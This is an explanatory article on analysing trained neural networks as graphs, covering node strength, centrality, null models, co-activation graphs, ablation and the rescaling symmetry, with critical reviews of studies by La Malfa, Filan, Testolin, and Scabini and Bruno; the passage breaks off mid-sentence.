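# Interpreting neural networks with graph measures on their weights and neurons

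## How a trained neural network is turned into a graph

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function built from many small computing units, called neurons, connected by adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights step by step until the function does its task well, but it doesn't explain how the finished network works. Interpretability research tries to explain this. One approach uses ideas from network science, which studies power grids, streets, friendships and brains as graphs, or points (nodes) joined by lines (edges). A neural network can be treated as a graph with neurons as nodes and weights as edges. Researchers can then look for the same features that network scientists look for in other graphs, such as important junctions, close-knit groups, or wiring patterns that appear more often than they would by chance.

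The approach is recent. *On Network Science and Mutual Information for Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reported that, to its authors' knowledge, nobody had used network concepts to understand the inside of deep networks. La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Neural Networks via Complex Network Theory*, date the first such study of a deep learning model to the same year. Computing a number from the graph is easy, but it is much harder to show that the number reflects something about what the network does. Whether it does depends partly on how the graph is drawn.

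### Neurons, layers and weights

In the simplest design, the fully connected network or multilayer perceptron (MLP), neurons stand in layers. The input layer holds the data, for instance one number per pixel of an image. One or more hidden layers transform these numbers, and the output layer gives the answer, for instance one score for each digit from 0 to 9. Each neuron after the input layer takes the values of all neurons in the layer before it, multiplies each value by the weight on that connection, adds up the products, and adds one more number of its own, the bias. The result is the neuron's pre-activation. For a neuron k with inputs a₁, a₂ and so on:

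z_k = w₁ₖ a₁ + w₂ₖ a₂ + … + b_k

An activation function then converts the pre-activation into the activation, the value that the neuron passes on. A common choice is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Without a non-linear step like this, any stack of layers would be equivalent to a single layer of weighted sums.

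After training, the weights and biases stay fixed, while the activations differ for every input.

### From weights to edges

The weight graph has one node per neuron and one edge per weight, and is built without input data. *Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks* (Kalogeropoulos, Bouritsas and Panagakis, 2026) describes it as a directed graph in which no path leads back to an earlier layer and no edge joins two neurons in the same layer. Neighbouring fully connected layers have every possible edge between them. This basic version omits the activation function. *Hcore-Init* (2020), a paper on choosing a network's starting weights, notes the same about its own graph.

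A graph suits a neural network better than a plain list of its weights does. Anyone can renumber the hidden neurons of a layer, moving their weights along with them, and the network will compute exactly the same function although its weight matrices now look different. The graph does not change, because a graph has no first or second node. *Graph Neural Networks for Learning Equivariant Representations of Neural Networks* (2024) builds its whole method on this fact. (Another freedom, in the scale of a ReLU neuron's weights, leaves the function alone but does alter the graph.)

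Published studies differ on whether to keep the direction of the edges and the signs of the weights. La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues (2021) keep both in *Characterizing Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks via Complex Networks*. Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) use undirected edges and absolute weights in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, so −3 and 3 count as equally strong. Taking absolute values discards the difference between a connection that excites a neuron and one that suppresses it. Signed weights keep that difference, but positive and negative weights can cancel when they are added.

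Biases are hard to represent as edges because a bias belongs to a single neuron and an edge needs two ends. Filan and colleagues leave biases out, as does the 2021 definition of node strength by La Malfa and colleagues. Lim, Maron and colleagues (2023), in *Graph Metanetworks for Processing Diverse Neural Architectures*, list three ways to keep them: as a label on the node, as an edge from the neuron to itself, or as edges from one extra "bias node" per layer, which is the option they prefer. They want every parameter in the graph because they feed it to a second neural network that learns to predict properties of the first. A network scientist who wants one readable number per neuron can leave some parameters out.

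Turning a convolutional network, the classic design for images, into a graph also requires deciding what the nodes and edges represent. A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, the kernel, across the image and reuses the same weights at every position. Each resulting output map is called a channel. If every position becomes a node, the graph grows quickly. In an example by Lim and colleagues, a kernel with 4 weights applied to an image of 4 × 4 pixels gives 16 edges. Filan and colleagues instead make each channel a node and set the edge between two channels to the sum of the absolute kernel weights that link them. Lim and colleagues also use channels as nodes, but draw a separate parallel edge for each position in the kernel. La Malfa and colleagues, in their 2024 paper, keep individual positions and link each patch of the input to the output value computed from it. A "neuron"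 with high strength in a convolutional network can therefore be a whole channel in one study and a single position in a channel in another.

A recurrent network feeds its hidden state back into itself at each step of a sequence, which would put loops in the graph. La Malfa and colleagues remove the loops by unrolling the network in time, with one copy of the hidden layer per step and edges from each copy to the next. A single recurrent weight therefore appears in the graph once per step.

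### A network small enough to measure by hand

The simplest measure of a neuron is its node strength, the sum of the weights on its edges. The sum can include the incoming edges, the outgoing edges, or both. An invented example is a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, two hidden ReLU neurons, h₁ and h₂, and one output, y, which adds up its weighted inputs. The weights into h₁ are 2 (from x₁) and −3 (from x₂). Both weights into h₂ are 1. The weights into y are 1 (from h₁) and 2 (from h₂). The biases are 1 for h₁, −2 for h₂ and 0 for y.

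| Neuron | Incoming sum | Outgoing sum | Node strength, signed | Node strength, absolute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | none | 2 + 1 = 3 | 3 | 3 |
| x₂ | none | −3 + 1 = −2 | −2 | 4 |
| h₁ | 2 − 3 = −1 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| h₂ | 1 + 1 = 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| y | 1 + 2 = 3 | none | 3 | 3 |

With signed weights, h₂ is the strongest neuron in the network and h₁ has zero strength. With absolute weights, h₁ is the strongest. Including biases can change the ranking again. *Deep Neural Networks as Complex Networks* (La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues, 2022) gives a formula that adds a neuron's bias to each of its incoming weights, under which h₁ scores 2 and h₂ scores 0. In the network itself, the bias enters the pre-activation once, but the formula counts it once per incoming edge. This matters little with two edges, but a neuron that reads a 28 × 28 image has 784, so its bias would count 784 times.

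### Centrality, communities and null models

Node strength is a centrality, meaning a score of how important a node is within a graph. Betweenness centrality counts how many of the shortest paths between other nodes run through a given node. PageRank, devised for ranking web pages, gives a node a high score when nodes with high scores link to it. In a fully connected network, all neurons in a hidden layer have the same neighbours, so if the graph records only which edges exist, every centrality is identical across the layer. Any differences must come from the weights. Finding shortest paths then requires a rule for converting weights into lengths, and there is no obvious rule for negative weights.

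A community is a group of nodes with more connection among themselves than one would expect by chance. The usual score for a division into communities is modularity. It takes each pair of nodes placed in the same group, subtracts from their actual edge weight the weight expected at random, and adds up the differences. The expected weight is kᵢkⱼ/2m, where kᵢ and kⱼ are the strengths of the two nodes and m is the total edge weight in the graph. (Filan and colleagues use a different score, the normalised cut, which is low when little weight crosses between groups.)

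"Expected at random" implies a null model, which is a randomised graph that keeps chosen properties of the real one and serves as the comparison. The properties kept determine what the comparison can reveal. Modularity's null model keeps the strength of each node but allows an edge between any two nodes, which suits friendship networks better than layered ones. In the small network above, with absolute weights, the expected edge weight between h₁ and h₂ is 6 × 4 / 20 = 1.2, although the architecture permits no edge between them.

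Filan and colleagues use a null model that preserves the layers. They shuffle the entries within each weight matrix, which keeps the architecture and each layer's weight values but changes which neurons the weights connect. For MLPs, they make 50 shuffled copies, measure each one, and see where the real network falls among them. The small network shows why this comparison is needed. The absolute weights into h₁ add up to 5 and those into h₂ add up to 2. When the four weights are shuffled, the 2 and the −3 land on the same neuron one time in three, and the gap is then just as large, so it is no evidence of learned structure.

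### Measures that do not carry over

Some popular measures from network science fail on layered graphs for reasons unrelated to learning. The clustering coefficient of a node is the share of its pairs of neighbours that are also joined to each other, and each joined pair forms a triangle with the node. In a social network, it measures how often two friends of one person know each other. A plain layered network has no triangles, because each edge joins adjacent layers and three steps of one layer up or down can never lead back to the start. The clustering coefficient is therefore zero for every neuron, before and after training. Comparing the network with a random graph of the same size, which does contain triangles, would misleadingly make it look remarkably unclustered.

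Skip connections can add triangles to the graph. Many modern networks use them to carry a layer's values past the next layers and add them back in further on. Lim and colleagues draw each such connection as an edge of weight 1. An edge that skips one hidden layer forms triangles with the edges into and out of that layer. Networks with the same architecture have the same triangles, whatever they have learned, and only the weights on the other two sides can differ.

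Mixed signs cause a different problem for node disparity, which measures how unevenly a node's weight is spread over its edges. To compute it, one divides each weight by the node's strength, squares the results and adds them. With positive weights, the result lies between 0 and 1, and it reaches 1 when a single edge carries all the weight. For the incoming weights of h₂ it is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, the lowest value two edges can give. But the incoming strength of h₁ is −1, so the formula gives 4 + 9 = 13, which is meaningless. If the two weights were 3 and −3, the formula would divide by zero. La Malfa and colleagues identified this problem in 2021 and replaced disparity with layer fluctuation, the standard deviation of node strength within a layer. This avoids the division, but large weights of opposite sign still cancel in node strength, so a neuron like h₁ still looks like one with hardly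 any weight.

### Distributions and random ensembles

Statistical physics describes a gas by the distribution of its molecules' speeds, rather than by listing the speed of each one. It also uses ensembles, which are large collections of systems that share a few properties and are otherwise random. Both methods work well for neural networks, where a single layer may have thousands of neurons and one neuron's strength means little on its own.

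La Malfa and colleagues (2022) derived the distribution of node strength in an untrained network analytically. If all weights are drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance σ², and all biases are zero, then the strength of a neuron with K incoming and outgoing edges is the sum of K such draws. The variances of independent draws add, so the strength is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance Kσ². With σ = 0.05, the standard deviation of the strength is 0.05 × √900 = 1.5 for a neuron with 900 edges and 0.5 for one with 100. A strength of 2 is therefore unremarkable in the first neuron but very rare in the second, purely because their neighbouring layers differ in width.

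The derivation stops being valid once training starts, because learning makes the weights depend on each other. It is still useful as a baseline, but a limited one, because training may make the weights larger, and the network will then differ from untrained networks even if its connections are arranged no differently. Filan and colleagues control for this with shuffled copies of the network, which contain the same trained weights. Physicists similarly compare the singular values of whole weight matrices with those of random matrices.

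### Graphs of activity, and ablation

Unlike these measures, which all start from the weights, a co-activation graph is built from the network's activations. One runs the network on a set of inputs, records the activations, and joins pairs of neurons with edges that carry the correlation between their activations. *Co-Activation Graph Analysis of Safety-Verified and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), a study of networks that choose actions, defines the graph this way, with undirected edges between neurons in any two layers. Two neurons can share an edge even if no weight connects them, for example because both depend on the same pixels.

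A graph built from correlations between neurons' activations can contain triangles, while the weight graph of a plain MLP has none and therefore has zero clustering. *ConwayNet* (2026) reports the clustering of a correlation graph for an ordinary MLP trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The graph joined hidden neurons by the positive correlations of their activations over 1,000 test images, and it had about six times the clustering of a random graph. Some of that clustering probably comes from using correlation, because two neurons that both correlate strongly with a third must also correlate with each other, and a random graph has no such constraint.

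Building a co-activation graph requires deciding which edges to keep, because almost every pair of neurons correlates a little. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026), which studies transformers, the design behind current language models, computes correlations among 4,096 units over 1,000 samples and keeps the 20 strongest for each unit, including negative ones. The choice of inputs matters even more. If the small network from earlier receives the four pairs (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the activation of h₁ is 1, 3, 0 and 0. The activation of h₂ is 0 each time, because its bias of −2 cancels or outweighs anything these inputs can add. A neuron whose activation never varies has no defined correlation with any other neuron, so h₂ has no edges in the co-activation graph, even though it is the strongest neuron in the signed weight graph. With only the last two inputs, h₁ would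 have no edges either.

Neither graph shows whether a neuron matters to the output, so researchers test this by ablation. They disable chosen neurons, usually by setting their activations to zero, and measure how the network's behaviour changes. On these inputs, ablating h₂, which has signed strength 4, changes none of the four outputs, while ablating h₁, which has signed strength 0, changes them from 1, 3, 0, 0 to all zeros.

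In a real network, ablation needs a comparison, just as a graph measure does. If removing the ten most central neurons lowers a network's accuracy by 5%, that figure means little without knowing how much accuracy falls when ten random neurons from the same layers are removed. Removing a neuron may also have no visible effect because another neuron does the same job, and a drop in accuracy can partly reflect later layers receiving a zero where they normally receive something else. Even so, ablation tests claims about importance directly. The 2025 study of action-choosing networks suggests that centrality in a co-activation graph can identify the neurons critical to performance. Comparing the effect of ablating those neurons with the effect of ablating an equal number of others would test this.

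## Neuron strength in large populations of small networks

The first researchers to apply network science to trained neural networks mostly studied the distribution of node strength. The studies below, from 2018 to 2022, use small networks trained on small images. Because the networks are small, a research group can train hundreds or thousands of them and check whether a pattern appears in most of them or only in one.

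### A deep belief network trained on digits

Testolin, Piccolini and Suweis (2018), in *Deep learning systems as complex networks*, analysed a deep belief network, a design that drew attention from 2006 and later fell out of favour. (La Malfa and colleagues, who date the first study of this kind to 2019, mean this one, in its journal version.) A deep belief network learns without labels. It adjusts itself until the images it generates resemble its training images. It consists of stacked pairs of layers, and within each pair, every neuron in one layer has a connection to every neuron in the other. Each weight works in both directions, so the weight graph is undirected by design. The learning rule for the weight between a lower neuron i and an upper neuron j is:

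Δwᵢⱼ = ε (⟨vᵢhⱼ⟩ in the data − ⟨vᵢhⱼ⟩ in the model)

The first term is how often the two neurons are active together when the lower layer holds a real image, and the second is how often they are active together when the network runs freely. The weight grows if the first term is larger than the second, and ε sets the size of the step.

The network had 784 inputs, one per pixel of an MNIST digit, and hidden layers of 500, 500 and 2,000 neurons, with about 1.6 million weights. The weights followed a bell curve around zero before training, but training skewed their distribution and moved their average below zero. Most neurons then had negative strength, though some reached 30 or 40. Testolin and colleagues also trained a single pair of layers on 80,000 patches of natural scenes. The weights again became skewed, with long tails, but their average stayed near zero. They suspect that the negative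 shift comes from MNIST's images, which show white digits on a uniform black background. If so, the usual sign of a neuron's strength depends partly on the kind of images used for training.

Testolin and colleagues then tried to connect strength with function. They represented each neuron's function by its receptive field, a picture of the pixels that excite or suppress it. For a neuron in the first hidden layer, the picture is its 784 incoming weights arranged as a 28 × 28 image. For deeper neurons, they averaged the pictures of the neurons below, weighted by the connections. They sorted the pictures into about 20 groups by visual similarity, removed weak edges from the graph, and compared the groups' average strength with their average number of remaining edges. The correlation was 0.56 in the first hidden layer and −0.71 in the second. They found no clear pattern behind these numbers and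 concluded that the analysis "hardly gives clear explanations on how the neural network works".

This negative result is unsurprising, because the strength of a first-layer neuron towards the input is the total brightness of its receptive field. A neuron tuned to a vertical stroke and one tuned to a horizontal stroke can have the same total, so strength doesn't capture the difference in orientation. The receptive fields are also computed from the weights rather than from recorded activity, so the comparison relates one summary of the weights to another.

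The strength distribution was more useful in the third hidden layer, where it had a sharp peak. The peak is at −8 to −10 in the paper's discussion but at about 10, without the minus sign, in its results section. All the neurons in the peak had exactly the same receptive field. Testolin and colleagues call them dead units and suggest that the layer had more neurons than it needed. The peak led to a recognisable group of neurons, but the receptive fields were needed to show what they had in common.

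### Measures for weights, neurons and layers

La Malfa and colleagues turned in 2021 to ordinary classifiers, which learn from labelled images. In *Characterizing Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks via Complex Networks*, La Malfa and colleagues measure a network at three levels. For the weights between a layer of N neurons and the next layer of M neurons, they compute the mean μ and the variance δ:

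μ = (1/NM) Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢⱼ

δ = (1/NM) Σᵢ Σⱼ (wᵢⱼ − μ)²

For each neuron k, they compute node strength, with incoming weights in the first sum and outgoing weights in the second:

sₖ = Σᵢ wᵢₖ + Σⱼ wₖⱼ

For each layer, they compute layer fluctuation, where s̄ is the average strength of the layer's N neurons:

Y = √( Σₖ (sₖ − s̄)² / N )

In the small invented network from earlier, the weights into the hidden layer are 2, −3, 1 and 1. Their mean is 0.25 and their variance is about 3.7. The two hidden neurons have signed strengths of 0 and 4. The mean strength is 2, and each neuron's strength is 2 away from it, so the layer fluctuation is also 2.

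Layer fluctuation replaces node disparity, which divides by a neuron's strength and so breaks down when positive and negative weights cancel. Suppose an untrained neuron has a large number K of incoming weights, drawn independently with mean 0 and variance σ². The sum of the squared weights is close to Kσ², and the strength is about √K σ z, where z is drawn from the standard normal distribution. Disparity is then about 1/z², so it exceeds 1, its supposed maximum, whenever z lies between −1 and 1, which happens for about 68% of neurons.

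La Malfa and colleagues also scale every input to lie between 0 and 1 and use ReLU neurons, so the values passed between neurons are never negative. A positive weight can then only raise the pre-activation of the neuron it leads to, and a negative weight can only lower it. A neuron's incoming strength is the pre-activation, apart from the bias, that it would have if every neuron feeding it had the value 1. For a neuron in the first hidden layer, that corresponds to a completely white image.

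### Accurate and inaccurate networks compared

In the main experiment, La Malfa and colleagues trained hundreds to thousands of networks on MNIST in each category. The categories differed in architecture (four fully connected layers, or two convolutional and two fully connected layers), size (around 10,000 or 100,000 parameters), and the distribution and spread of the starting weights. They sorted the networks by test accuracy into ten bins, each 0.1 wide and holding at least 50 networks, and compared the distributions of the three measures across the bins. The best networks reached an accuracy of 0.98.

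The distribution of weights differed little between weak and accurate networks. As accuracy rose, it flattened slightly and its tails grew heavier, while its mean stayed the same. The difference was even harder to see in convolutional networks. Node strength differed much more. It formed a narrow peak around zero in the weakest networks but was spread widely, with heavy tails, in accurate ones. In the second and third layers of some accurate fully connected networks, it had two peaks, one positive and one negative, with few neurons in between. The convolutional layers of accurate networks had especially heavy positive tails. The distribution of layer fluctuation also flattened as accuracy rose, and in a few cases it had several peaks.

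Sums of weights can change a lot when the weights hardly change, because adding up many weights magnifies small shifts that they share. Suppose each neuron in a layer has 900 incoming weights with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.05, and training adds 0.005 to every incoming weight of half the neurons and subtracts 0.005 from every incoming weight of the others. The mean of all the weights stays the same and their standard deviation grows by only half a percent, but the incoming strengths split into two groups centred on 4.5 and −4.5, each with a standard deviation of 1.5. Node strength can therefore show whether the weights on the same neuron have moved together, which the weight distribution cannot.

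Larger weights also widen the distribution, so it is harder to tell how much of the widening comes from such joint movement. Shuffling the weights within each trained layer, as Filan and colleagues do, would separate the two effects, but La Malfa and colleagues instead compare the accuracy bins with one another.

The trend did not hold for one batch of fully connected networks, whose initial weights were normally distributed with a spread of 0.5 instead of 0.05. On all three measures, the most accurate of these networks had a narrower distribution than expected from the trend. The paper variously describes the 0.5 as a variance, a support and a scaling factor. If it is a standard deviation, the initial strength of a neuron with 900 edges has a standard deviation of about 15, compared with 1.5 for the smaller spread. A wide strength distribution therefore does not always indicate an accurate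 network, because the relationship depends on the initial weights.

La Malfa and colleagues also followed a single network with four convolutional and two fully connected layers as it trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. It reached an accuracy of about 0.7. Layer fluctuation grew with accuracy in every layer except the fifth. The node strength of the convolutional layers fell steadily, and its distribution developed many narrow spikes. La Malfa and colleagues take the spikes as a hint that particular pixels strongly activate a few receptive fields. But the calculation of node strength doesn't use pixels, and reusing one kernel across the image could produce spikes by itself. If each position counts as a neuron, all positions in a channel away from the border have the same strength. Each channel would then form its own spike as the kernels become more different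 from each other.

### The confound with training time

A serious weakness of the accuracy bins is that networks in the weaker bins have generally had less training than those in the stronger ones. Almost any network trained to the end on MNIST becomes accurate. La Malfa and colleagues explain that networks that settle at, say, 40% accuracy on their own are very hard to obtain, so they filled the weaker bins partly by stopping training early. Weights drift away from their starting values during training, so any measure that grows with the number of training steps will separate the bins, whether or not it has anything to do with recognising digits.

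One way to test this is to train a second population for the same number of steps on images with randomly reassigned labels. Those networks' weights would also change, but their accuracy on new images would stay at chance. If their strength distributions widened just as much, the widening would be a sign of training in general rather than of learning the task.

### Adding the input data

La Malfa and colleagues' earlier measures did not take the input data into account, so their 2022 extension, *Deep Neural Networks as Complex Networks*, adds two that do. The first, Neurons Strength, is the pre-activation, computed on images sampled from the data. The second is the activation. They also add autoencoders, networks that learn to reproduce their own input, and vary the depth and the activation function, with pools of 30 networks for each setting.

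The most informative result is that node strength, the older measure, had little or no correlation with its newer, data-based counterpart in fully connected networks with seven layers. This is partly because incoming strength gives every input the same value, as in an all-white image, whereas most pixels of a real digit are black and contribute nothing to the pre-activation, however large their weights. A neuron may have many strong positive weights at the corners of the image and never receive a signal through them. At least in these networks, strength is a poor guide to how strongly a neuron responds to the images it was trained on.

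The new measures separated the types of network more clearly than the old ones. On MNIST, node strength looked very similar whether the neurons used no activation function, a ReLU or a sigmoid (an S-shaped function that maps every number to between 0 and 1). The activations looked different in each case, partly because ReLU turns all negative numbers into zeros and a sigmoid pushes large positive numbers towards 1 and large negative ones towards 0, whatever the network has learned. Likewise, the input layer showed peaks at 0 and 1 for MNIST and a more varied distribution for CIFAR-10, which reflects a difference between the two sets of images. Less predictably, the three layers of shallow networks resembled the first, second and last layers of seven-layer ones.

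By 2024, La Malfa and colleagues themselves described the earlier measures as purely topological, because they take no account of the input data.

### Four thousand networks with different starting weights

Training every network in a population for the same length of time avoids the problem of early stopping. Scabini and Bruno (2021) did this in *Structure and Performance of Fully Connected Neural Networks* with 4,000 networks, 1,000 for each of four image tasks. Each network had 784 inputs, hidden layers of 200 and 100 ReLU neurons, ten outputs and no biases, for a total of 177,800 weights. All trained for 30 passes over the data, with the images in the same order. Within each task, the networks differed only in their random starting weights.

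The tasks were MNIST, Fashion MNIST (pictures of clothing), a greyscale version of CIFAR-10, and KTH-TIPS (photographs of materials such as cork and linen). Each has ten classes, so guessing gives an accuracy of about 10%.

| Task | Worst 100 networks | All 1,000 networks | Best 100 networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 54.3% | 78.8% | 93.8% |
| Fashion MNIST | 27.8% | 60.7% | 81.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 17.6% | 23.4% | 27.4% |
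| KTH-TIPS | 11.4% | 14.6% | 19.8% |

These are poor results, even for the time. Scabini and Bruno wanted networks of varied quality, so they drew the starting weights uniformly from −0.9 to 0.9. That gives a standard deviation of 0.52, about eleven times what the common Glorot method would give for the first layer of this network. In many of the networks, training evidently never overcame these large starting weights. The sample therefore replaces one confound with another, because differences in accuracy now come from chance differences in the starting weights.

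Scabini and Bruno computed eight centralities for each hidden neuron, averaged them over each layer, and plotted the 100 best and the 100 worst Fashion MNIST networks. For several of the measures, including node strength, a straight line separates the two groups almost completely. Three others (the average strength of a neuron's neighbours and two measures based on paths through the graph) showed no relation to accuracy. The plot leaves out the 800 networks in between, so it doesn't show how well strength would predict the accuracy of a typical network. Scabini and Bruno had reported in an earlier poster on 1,000 networks, *Artificial neural networks and complex networks*, that hidden neurons in accurate networks had negative average strength, both incoming and outgoing, while those in inaccurate networks had positive average strength.

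Different starting weights may explain why Scabini and Bruno's results seem to conflict with those of La Malfa and colleagues. Scabini and Bruno found that the best networks had unusually many neurons with a strength just below zero, whereas La Malfa and colleagues found few neurons near zero in accurate networks whose starting weights had a spread of 0.05. Scabini and Bruno used a spread of 0.52, close to the 0.5 at which La Malfa and colleagues also found narrower distributions in their best networks. Both studies fit the account that successful training brings strengths into a workable range, from below if the starting weights are very small and from above if they are very large.

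### Subgraph centrality

The other measure that Scabini and Bruno emphasise is subgraph centrality. It counts the closed walks that start and end at a node, where a walk may use the same edge repeatedly. Longer walks count for less, because the number of walks with ℓ steps is divided by ℓ! (that is, 1 × 2 × … × ℓ). The sum over all lengths has a compact form:

SG(i) = Σⱼ uⱼ(i)² exp(λⱼ)

Here the λⱼ are the eigenvalues of the graph's connection matrix, and uⱼ(i) is node i's entry in the eigenvector for λⱼ. Scabini and Bruno used only the positive connections in this calculation. They found higher subgraph centrality in the less accurate networks and suggest that it may reflect saturated neurons, which have stopped learning because their training signal has vanished or exploded.

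With positive weights drawn as in this study, the largest eigenvalue starts at roughly 95, while all the others lie below 20. The formula takes exponentials of the eigenvalues, so exp(95) is far larger than every other term. That factor is the same for all neurons in a network, and raising the largest eigenvalue by 1 multiplies every neuron's centrality by about 2.7. This suggests that differences between networks mostly reflect how much positive weight each network contains as a whole, and that a neuron's own position matters much less. This would explain why Scabini and Bruno found a total correlation between the average subgraph centralities of the first and second hidden layers. It would also make the measure a rather indirect way to detect too much positive weight in a network.

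### Six types of neuron

Scabini and Bruno also grouped individual neurons, with a method they call Bag-of-Neurons. It borrows from text analysis, where a document can be summarised by how often each word occurs in it. They first dropped measures that duplicated others, which left node strength, subgraph centrality and bipartite clustering. The last of these is high when a neuron's positive connections lead to the same neurons as those of others in its layer. Each neuron thus became a point with three coordinates. For each task, they pooled the 300,000 hidden neurons of all 1,000 networks and divided the points into groups with k-means, an algorithm that places a chosen number of centres so that points lie as close as possible to their nearest centre. To choose the number, they tried values from 2 to 18 and looked for the point at which adding more groups stopped helping much. It came out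 at around six for every task. These are the centres for Fashion MNIST, with each measure divided by its largest value:

| Type | Node strength | Bipartite clustering | Subgraph centrality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.42 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| 2 | −0.24 | 0.72 | 0.08 |
| 3 | −0.08 | 0.81 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 0.04 | 0.86 | 0.35 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.09 |
| 6 | 0.31 | 0.88 | 0.13 |

A network can then be described by how many neurons of each type it has. Type 3 made up around 30% of the hidden neurons in the best networks and was less common in the worst, where type 4 was more common. The centres were similar across all four tasks, which Scabini and Bruno take as a sign that universal patterns emerge in such networks.

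The six types may not be distinct kinds of neuron. Clustering rises almost in step with strength, since both depend on how many positive connections a neuron has. Five of the types therefore look like slices along one scale, from neurons with mostly negative connections to neurons with mostly positive ones. Only subgraph centrality sets type 4 apart, and if that measure mainly reflects the whole network, type 4 may just contain neurons from networks with a lot of positive weight. K-means also divides data into as many groups as requested, even when the points form a continuous cloud, and the curve used to choose the number of groups can bend in that case too.

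The similarity across tasks could also come from the starting weights, which followed the same distribution for every task, rather than from training. The six types appear even in the KTH-TIPS networks, which have an average accuracy of 14.6% and so have learned very little about materials. Applying the method to the 4,000 networks before training would show whether the types are already present. Scabini and Bruno leave the question of how these properties emerge from random weights to later work.

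### Predicting accuracy and explaining a network

Even a perfect correlation between strength and accuracy would leave the main question of interpretability unanswered. Accuracy is a single number for a whole network, and it is easier to measure by running the network on test images. The fact that accurate networks have many neurons with slightly negative strength does not show which of those neurons respond to a sleeve or a shoe, or how the network combines them to recognise a coat. One can even change the strengths of neurons in a trained ReLU network without changing the function it computes.

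*Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) reports an analysis of 10,000 randomly wired networks trained on MNIST, in which regression models predicted test accuracy from properties of the wiring. It adds that a graph neural network, which takes the whole graph as input, can predict accuracy well without hand-picked properties if no explanation is needed.

A correlation also doesn't show whether strength influences accuracy or both result from the starting weights. Scabini, De Baets and Bruno (2022) addressed this question more directly in *Improving Deep Neural Network Random Initialization Through Neuronal Rewiring* by changing the strength of neurons before training. Such an experiment can show whether strength matters for learning, but finding out what a given neuron contributes to the trained network would require ablation or recordings of its activity. Scabini and Bruno's 2021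 study includes no ablation.

### Pruning and bottlenecks

La Malfa and colleagues suggest two practical uses for their measures, one of which is pruning, or removing neurons to make a network smaller. They reason that a neuron with very high strength passes on a strong signal, while one with a strength near zero contributes little and may be dispensable. They recommend first using extreme value statistics to calculate how improbable a given strength is. They reported no pruning experiment in 2021 or 2022.

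There are reasons to doubt that this rule would work. In the small invented network, h₁ has zero strength because its incoming and outgoing sums cancel, yet it was the only hidden neuron that affected the output on the four inputs tried. In real networks, strengths near zero are often the most common, and Scabini and Bruno's best networks had more such neurons than their worst. The dead units that Testolin and colleagues found look like better candidates for removal because they duplicate one another, but their strength was far from zero. They left it to future work to find how many edges one could delete before the network fails.

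The other suggested use is finding bottlenecks, layers that hinder the flow of information. La Malfa and colleagues look for them where the range of strengths suddenly narrows. In 2022 they found one at the sixth layer of fully connected networks trained on CIFAR-10. It appeared in all three sizes they compared, which had 28,000, 450,000 and 7 million parameters and accuracies of 0.38, 0.49 and 0.54. Since the best and worst networks had the same bottleneck, the bottleneck alone cannot explain their difference in accuracy.

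Untrained networks can already show such drops, because strengths vary less in a layer with narrow neighbours. Layer fluctuation is also lower in such a layer. If a layer has n neurons with K edges each, and the weights are independent with variance σ², the squared layer fluctuation equals Kσ²/n times a chi-squared random variable with n − 1 degrees of freedom. La Malfa and colleagues derive the special case in which n and K are equal. On average, the squared fluctuation is close to Kσ². A drop at the sixth layer is therefore only interesting if it is larger than the drop in an untrained network of the same shape. To show that such a layer holds a network back, one could widen it, retrain the network and see whether accuracy improves more than after widening a different layer by the same amount. La Malfa and colleagues did not try this in either study.

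## Why weights alone do not fix what a network computes

Networks with very different weights can compute exactly the same function, so a graph measure of the weights can change a great deal while the function stays the same. The weight graph also contains no input data, so it can't show which connections carry a signal when the network runs.

### One function, many weight graphs

Suppose a ReLU neuron has incoming weights 1 and 2, no bias and a single outgoing weight of 3. Its node strength is 1 + 2 + 3 = 6. Multiplying the incoming weights by 10 and dividing the outgoing weight by 10 gives 10, 20 and 0.3, and the strength rises to 30.3. For any inputs a₁ and a₂, the neuron still passes the same amount to the next layer:

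3 × ReLU(a₁ + 2a₂) = 0.3 × ReLU(10a₁ + 20a₂)

If both inputs are 1, each side equals 9. The two sides always agree because ReLU(cz) = c × ReLU(z) for every positive number c. This property is called the rescaling symmetry. Any bias on the neuron must be multiplied by the same factor as the incoming weights. The factor has to be positive because a ReLU treats positive and negative numbers differently. Sigmoid neurons lack the symmetry, since doubling the input of a sigmoid doesn't double its output.

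| Quantity | Weights 1, 2 and 3 | Weights 10, 20 and 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Signs of the weights | all positive | all positive |
| Products along the two paths | 3 and 6 | 3 and 6 |
| Incoming strength | 3 | 30 |
| Outgoing strength | 3 | 0.3 |
| Node strength | 6 | 30.3 |

Multiplying a neuron's incoming weights by a positive factor c and its outgoing weights by 1/c does not change the sign of any weight. It also leaves the product of the weights along any path through the neuron unchanged, because c and 1/c cancel. This holds for whole paths from the input layer to the output layer, even if every hidden neuron has its own factor. However, path products are hard to use as a summary because there are so many of them. The networks of Scabini and Bruno have 177,800 weights but about 157 million paths from a pixel to an output.

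Rescaling changes most network science measures. These include the mean and variance of the weights, the strength of single neurons, the layer fluctuation, the shortest paths, the division into communities and the singular values of the weight matrices.

Signed strength is especially easy to manipulate. After rescaling by c, a neuron with incoming sum s_in and outgoing sum s_out has strength c × s_in + s_out / c. If the incoming sum is 3 and the outgoing sum is −3, the strength is 0 for c = 1, 29.7 for c = 10 and −29.7 for c = 0.1. Choosing c suitably can give this neuron any strength. A rule that prunes neurons with a strength near zero, as La Malfa and colleagues proposed in 2021, would remove the version with c = 1 and keep the version with c = 10, although both do the same thing.

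### Does training settle the scale?

One reply is that nobody rescales neurons in practice. Training produces one particular set of weights, and if it always strikes a similar balance between incoming and outgoing weights, strengths are comparable after all. Du, Hu and Lee (2018), in *Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models*, proved a result that supports part of this reply. They studied gradient flow, an idealised form of training with infinitely small steps. For every hidden neuron, gradient flow keeps this difference constant:

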